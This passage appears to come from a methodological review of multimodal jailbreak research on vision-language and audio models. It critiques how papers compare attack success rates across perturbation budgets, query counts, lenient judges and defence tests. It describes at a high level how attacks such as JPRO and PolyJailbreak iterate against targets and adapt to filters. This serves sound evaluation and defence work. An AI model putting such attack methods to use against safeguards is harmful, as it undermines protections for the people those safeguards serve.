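Their ranking above BAP is much more doubtful. They reused the images BAP's developers had published, which were made with a perturbation limit of 32/255 and 3,000 optimisation steps, rather than optimising new ones for each target. On MM-SafetyBench, a large set of requests with images, BAP scored 45.8% against their 46.9% on LLaVA-1.5, but 1.7% against their 47.4% on Qwen-VL. The Qwen-VL gap compares an image made for the target with one made for another model, so it measures how badly BAP's images transfer, not how strong BAP would be with the same access.

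The results on closed models are also uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of figures. The success rates in the main text are 52.0% on GPT-4o, 39.6% on Claude 3.5 and 54.8% on Gemini 1.5, while the averages in the appendix are 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8%. The older attack succeeded 10.0% of the time on GPT-4o, so the newer attack's lead on that model is either 42 or 7 percentage points.

### One budget and a lenient judge

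Song and colleagues ran JailBound at ε = 8/255 for 100 to 150 steps. In their experimental setup, they don't give an ε or a step count for the rival attacks. They acknowledge in their limitations that they used a fixed set of budgets and that a finer study of perturbation size would help.

They also did something that more papers should copy. They scored the unmodified input and each half of the attack separately:

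| Input | Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5-VL | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.1% | 30.7% | 57.7% |
| Altered image only | 82.0% | 54.8% | 74.0% |
| Altered text only | 80.4% | 66.2% | 82.1% |
| Image and text altered together | 94.4% | 91.4% | 97.2% |

The headline 94.4% on Llama 3.2 therefore includes 73 percentage points that need no attack. Some of those points come from the requests, which include financial and legal questions that a model may reasonably answer. Others come from the judge, which counts any response as a success unless it contains a phrase from a fixed list. Off-topic text can count as a success, and a harmful answer with a caveat can count as a failure because the list includes "however" and "please note".

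The attack still clearly works. On requests about illegal activity, where compliance is more obviously a failure, success on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 2.9% to 82.4%, a larger increase than any plausible difference in judging would produce.

JailBound's ranking against other attacks depends on the target. On GPT-4o, JailBound's images and text scored 75.2%, and the next-best attack, UMK, scored 50.8%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, JailBound led FigStep by 56.6% to 47.6% overall, but FigStep led by 19.6% to 1.0% on illegal activity and by 27.0% to 6.1% on hate speech. JailBound's overall lead on Claude came from other categories, including financial advice, where the baseline was already 81.4%. For someone who cares about clearly harmful requests, FigStep may rank above JailBound on Claude.

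### Effort in black-box attacks

JPRO has no ε, but Zhou and colleagues published the most complete account of effort in the sample. The attack draws up several plans for each request and pursues each one in a conversation of several turns. These are some of the success rates on GPT-4o for 2,000 requests:

| Plans | 1 turn | 3 turns | 6 turns | 7 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.50% | 13.50% | 20.85% | 22.50% | 23.45% |
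| 3 | 14.00% | 24.05% | 39.10% | 43.35% | 46.60% |
| 5 | 15.45% | 34.05% | 51.10% | 60.95% | 61.70% |

In the main comparison, JPRO uses five plans and seven turns, which allows 35 target calls per request before restarts. With that budget it scores 60.95%, far above FigStep at 13.85% and Visual-RolePlay, an attack built on role-play images, at 23.20%. With one plan and one turn, JPRO scores 6.50%, less than either.

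The paper doesn't report how many tries these rival attacks had. If every FigStep request had the same chance of success, 35 independent tries would raise its success rate from 13.85% to more than 99%. If the same requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 13.85%. The published numbers aren't enough to narrow that range, so we can't tell from them which attack is better at equal effort.

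IDEATOR is a closer comparison for JPRO because it also revises its attempts over several rounds. JPRO beat it by 6 to 28 points in all 12 tests, which covered six models and two sets of requests, and that is too consistent to be chance. But on GPT-4o with the 2,000 requests, JPRO scored 51.10% when it had one fewer turn per plan, while IDEATOR scored 51.35%. A small difference in allowed effort could therefore account for JPRO's whole lead in that test.

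The judge may also favour JPRO. GPT-4o scores each response to guide the attack and, with a different prompt, also judges the final result. An attack that continues until GPT-4o gives a full score will tend to find responses that GPT-4o wrongly scores as successes. If the false-positive rate were 1%, 35 independent failed responses to a request would have about a 30% chance of including at least one false success.

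Zhou and colleagues gave every attack that needs an assistant model the same one, GPT-4.1, which papers often neglect to do. JPRO's better results therefore didn't come from a stronger assistant model.

PolyJailbreak can take up to 15 steps per request. Wang and colleagues compared its search method with random search and an evolutionary algorithm, using the same pipeline and the same first five steps. On GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, PolyJailbreak was more than ten points ahead at the fifth step. This is the cleanest equal-effort comparison in the four 2025 papers, and it supports the paper's claim that the learned search helps.

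They don't give attempt counts for the ten published attacks in their main comparison. PolyJailbreak averaged 83.3% over eight models, 18 points above the next best. That average hides a different order on closed models:

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyJailbreak | 97.5% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| FlipAttack | 90.8% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 46.0% | 80.9% |

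FlipAttack applies a simple text transformation, with no image or search. It does slightly better here on average, but its overall score is low because the small open models often fail to understand its prompts. On these results, a user who controls the whole input and wants to attack a closed model would have no reason to prefer the multimodal attack.

### How much could repetition explain?

Even if a paper has no repeated-sampling baseline, readers can sometimes use its results to calculate an upper limit on what repetition could have achieved. If the average chance of success on one try is p, repetition helps most when every request has that same chance. The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, therefore gives the highest success rate that N independent tries could reach.

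Wang and colleagues scored the original requests without any attack. If those scores come from one response each, the ceilings for 15 tries are:

| Target | Original request | Ceiling for 15 tries | PolyJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 22.8% | 98% | 98.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.3% | 97% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 46% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 26% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5% | 20% | 86.0% |
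| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5% | 7% | 34.5% |

PolyJailbreak's success on the four closed models is far too high for repetition to explain, even allowing for sampling error. The 4.0% on GPT-4o comes from 400 requests, so the true rate could be as high as 6.4%, which would raise the ceiling on success from repetition to 63%.

On the two LLaVA models, the ceiling roughly equals the attack's score. Repetition probably wouldn't reach the ceiling, since some requests must be harder than others, but only a test could show how much the attack adds.

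The same calculation gives weaker support for JPRO. GPT-4o complied with 3.7% of the 2,000 requests when they came with a blank image, which gives a ceiling of 73% for 35 tries. JPRO scored 60.95%. Repetition would probably score well below its ceiling, but a paper needs to run the baseline when that ceiling is higher than its method's score.

### Audio studies use two kinds of limit

Audio studies usually limit either the size of the change to the sound wave or the signal-to-noise ratio. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* limits the size of the change and reports results at ε = 0.01, while *SpeechGuard* limits the signal-to-noise ratio, with attacks at about 60 decibels.

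Audio samples are usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1. On that scale, if a recording has a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, noise that changes every sample by ε = 0.01 has a tenth of the amplitude and a hundredth of the power, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels. At 60 decibels, the noise would have an amplitude of only 0.0001. For a quieter recording with an amplitude of 0.02, the same ε allows noise at a ratio of 6 decibels, which most listeners would notice at once. A fixed ε therefore allows more noise relative to the speech in quieter recordings, while a fixed ratio reduces the noise along with the speech.

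A success rate at ε = 0.01 can't be ranked against one at 60 decibels unless someone measures both quantities for both attacks. This would take little work because it needs only the finished recordings, but it would not replace new runs under a shared limit.

The audio studies have their own strengths. *SpeechGuard* includes a random-noise baseline, and *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* tests three budgets. The audio version of Best-of-N has no ε, so it belongs in a separate column with its number of tries.

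### What benchmarks standardise

A shared benchmark could remove many of these differences. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, set out to do this because papers on multimodal jailbreaks use different comparison methods and defences, which makes their results hard to compare. Their toolbox standardises three things:

- the requests, which cover 50 categories of harm and come as questions, commands and statements
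- the code, with 13 attacks and 15 defences
- the scoring, which rates how harmful a response is, how well it matches the request and how detailed it is

The evaluation covered 18 models, ten open and eight closed. The three-part score improves on a single success rate because garbled replies that a binary judge wrongly counts as successes should still score low on matching the request and on detail.

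The toolbox doesn't by itself put the attacks at equal budgets. Its general formula for white-box attacks doesn't fix the set of permitted changes, so each attack can keep its own. Two of the white-box attacks it describes are versions of Qi and colleagues' method, one that alters an existing image and one that optimises random noise. The original study set no limit on distortion for the noise version. Running both versions with the same code and judge still compares attacks at different values of ε.

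Most of the black-box attacks in the toolbox give the model text, pictures or rearranged images and have no natural ε, so the effort budget matters more for them. Some make one image from a template, while others repeatedly revise a request using the model's responses. A table that lists them together needs to show the number of calls to the target model beside each score.

*OpenRT* goes further on distortion by limiting ε for white-box image attacks, but it sets no similar limit for text attacks. Jia and colleagues also list MMJ-Bench, an earlier benchmark with six attacks, four defences and six target models. It reports success rates for both attacks and defences, but the number of attacks and defences doesn't show whether they had equal resources.

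These benchmarks are good evidence that a model is vulnerable to some attack in the collection, but weaker evidence about which attack is best. Their developers could improve them without adding new attacks, by turning ε and the maximum number of target calls into settings that apply to every run and printing both beside each score.

### Weak attacks flatter defences

In a defence test, by contrast, the defence's inventor benefits from a weak attack. An attack with too small an ε, too few steps or an out-of-date image will make almost any defence look strong.

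Papers need to state both the training ε and the test ε. The training ε limits the size of the changes that the defended model was trained to resist, and the test ε limits the size of the changes that the attacker may make afterwards. If a developer trains and tests at 4/255, a good result shows that the model resists changes of the size used in training, but not whether it resists changes of 16/255.

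In 2024, Hossain and Imteaj trained Sim-CLIP+, an image encoder, to resist altered images and tested it against jailbreak images at ε = 16/255 and 128/255. Testing far above the usual budgets is good practice, but these two values differ by a factor of eight, and a defence can fail anywhere between them. The defended encoder in *Robust CLIP*, for example, weakened mostly above 32/255.

A more serious fault is to test a defence with images made for the undefended model. Xu and colleagues tried a defence that fine-tunes MiniGPT-4 so that their networks predict less success. The results look impressive:

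| Attack | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| Qi and colleagues' attack | 63.4% | 22.6% |
| JPA | 79.9% | 16.5% |
| FigStep | 61.6% | 32.8% |

After fine-tuning, JPA does slightly worse than no attack. An attacker can always send the unaltered image, so a working JPA should never fall below that baseline. The attack probably used its old images or its old prediction networks, neither of which fits the changed model. The fall from 51.5% to 19.1% with no attack is sound evidence that the model refuses more often, but JPA's fall from 79.9% to 16.5% is weak evidence of how the model would fare against an attacker who optimises a new image. Xu and colleagues describe this test as exploratory, which is fair.

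Li and colleagues did something similar for a different purpose. They forced Qwen-VL to pay more attention to the part of the input that carries its instructions, and the success rate of their 32/255 image fell from 88% to 26%. They deliberately kept the image the same to test whether lost attention was causing the jailbreaks, and the design is right for that question. It is incomplete as a test of a defence because the attacker had no chance to adapt the image. The test also used only 50 requests, so the difference between 76% success at a weaker setting of the defence and 84% at a middle one is only four requests.

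Their tests of image processing have the same limit. Saving the image as a high-quality JPEG cut success on Qwen-VL from 92% to 6%. Any service that compresses uploads would stop this image, but an attacker could account for compression when making another.

Zhou and colleagues let their attack, JPRO, adapt to a defence. They built filters to detect four of its tactics and ran the attack with the filters in place. JPRO's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 65.5% to 27.5%, while FigStep's fell from 7.0% to 5.5%. JPRO still succeeded far more often than FigStep. Its 27.5% is also a more believable estimate of how much the defence fails to stop than they would have got by reusing inputs made before the filters were added.

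### Why the gaps persist

Researchers would probably give computing time as their first reason for these gaps, though it excuses some better than others. At the speed Xu and colleagues measured, Qi and colleagues' attack takes about 6.5 hours to produce one universal image. Running it at four budgets would take 26 hours, which is feasible for a group that used 32 card-hours to prepare its own method. Finding separate minimum distances for 200 requests, with ten searches for each, would take about a year and a half at 6.5 hours per search, so a study would need much shorter runs.

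Research on related attacks suggests that matched curves are feasible. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, which tries to change what a VLM sees, ran three attacks at five values of ε on the same image pairs and produced 7,035 altered images. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* also tested several values of ε and found large differences between targets. One model exceeded 45% at the larger budgets, while another stayed near 2% at every budget. A test at a single ε could not have shown that the second model's curve was flat.

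Calls to the target model are the main expense in black-box attacks. A full repetition baseline for JPRO would need 70,000 calls per model (35 tries for each of 2,000 requests). A random sample of 100 requests would need 3,500 calls and would be enough to tell a 20% success rate from a 60% one.

Closed models make attacks hard to compare fairly, however much funding researchers have. White-box attacks can be tested on GPT-4o or Claude only with images made on another model. Comparing their results with those of a black-box attack that learned from the target's own responses therefore measures differences in access as much as differences in method. Companies also update and withdraw models, so later researchers may be unable to rerun an attack on the version originally tested.

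Many of the newer attacks also have no natural ε, which is why the distortion columns for JPRO and PolyJailbreak are empty. But calls to the target model are a natural measure of effort for both attacks, and their papers could have reported the number of calls for every competing method.
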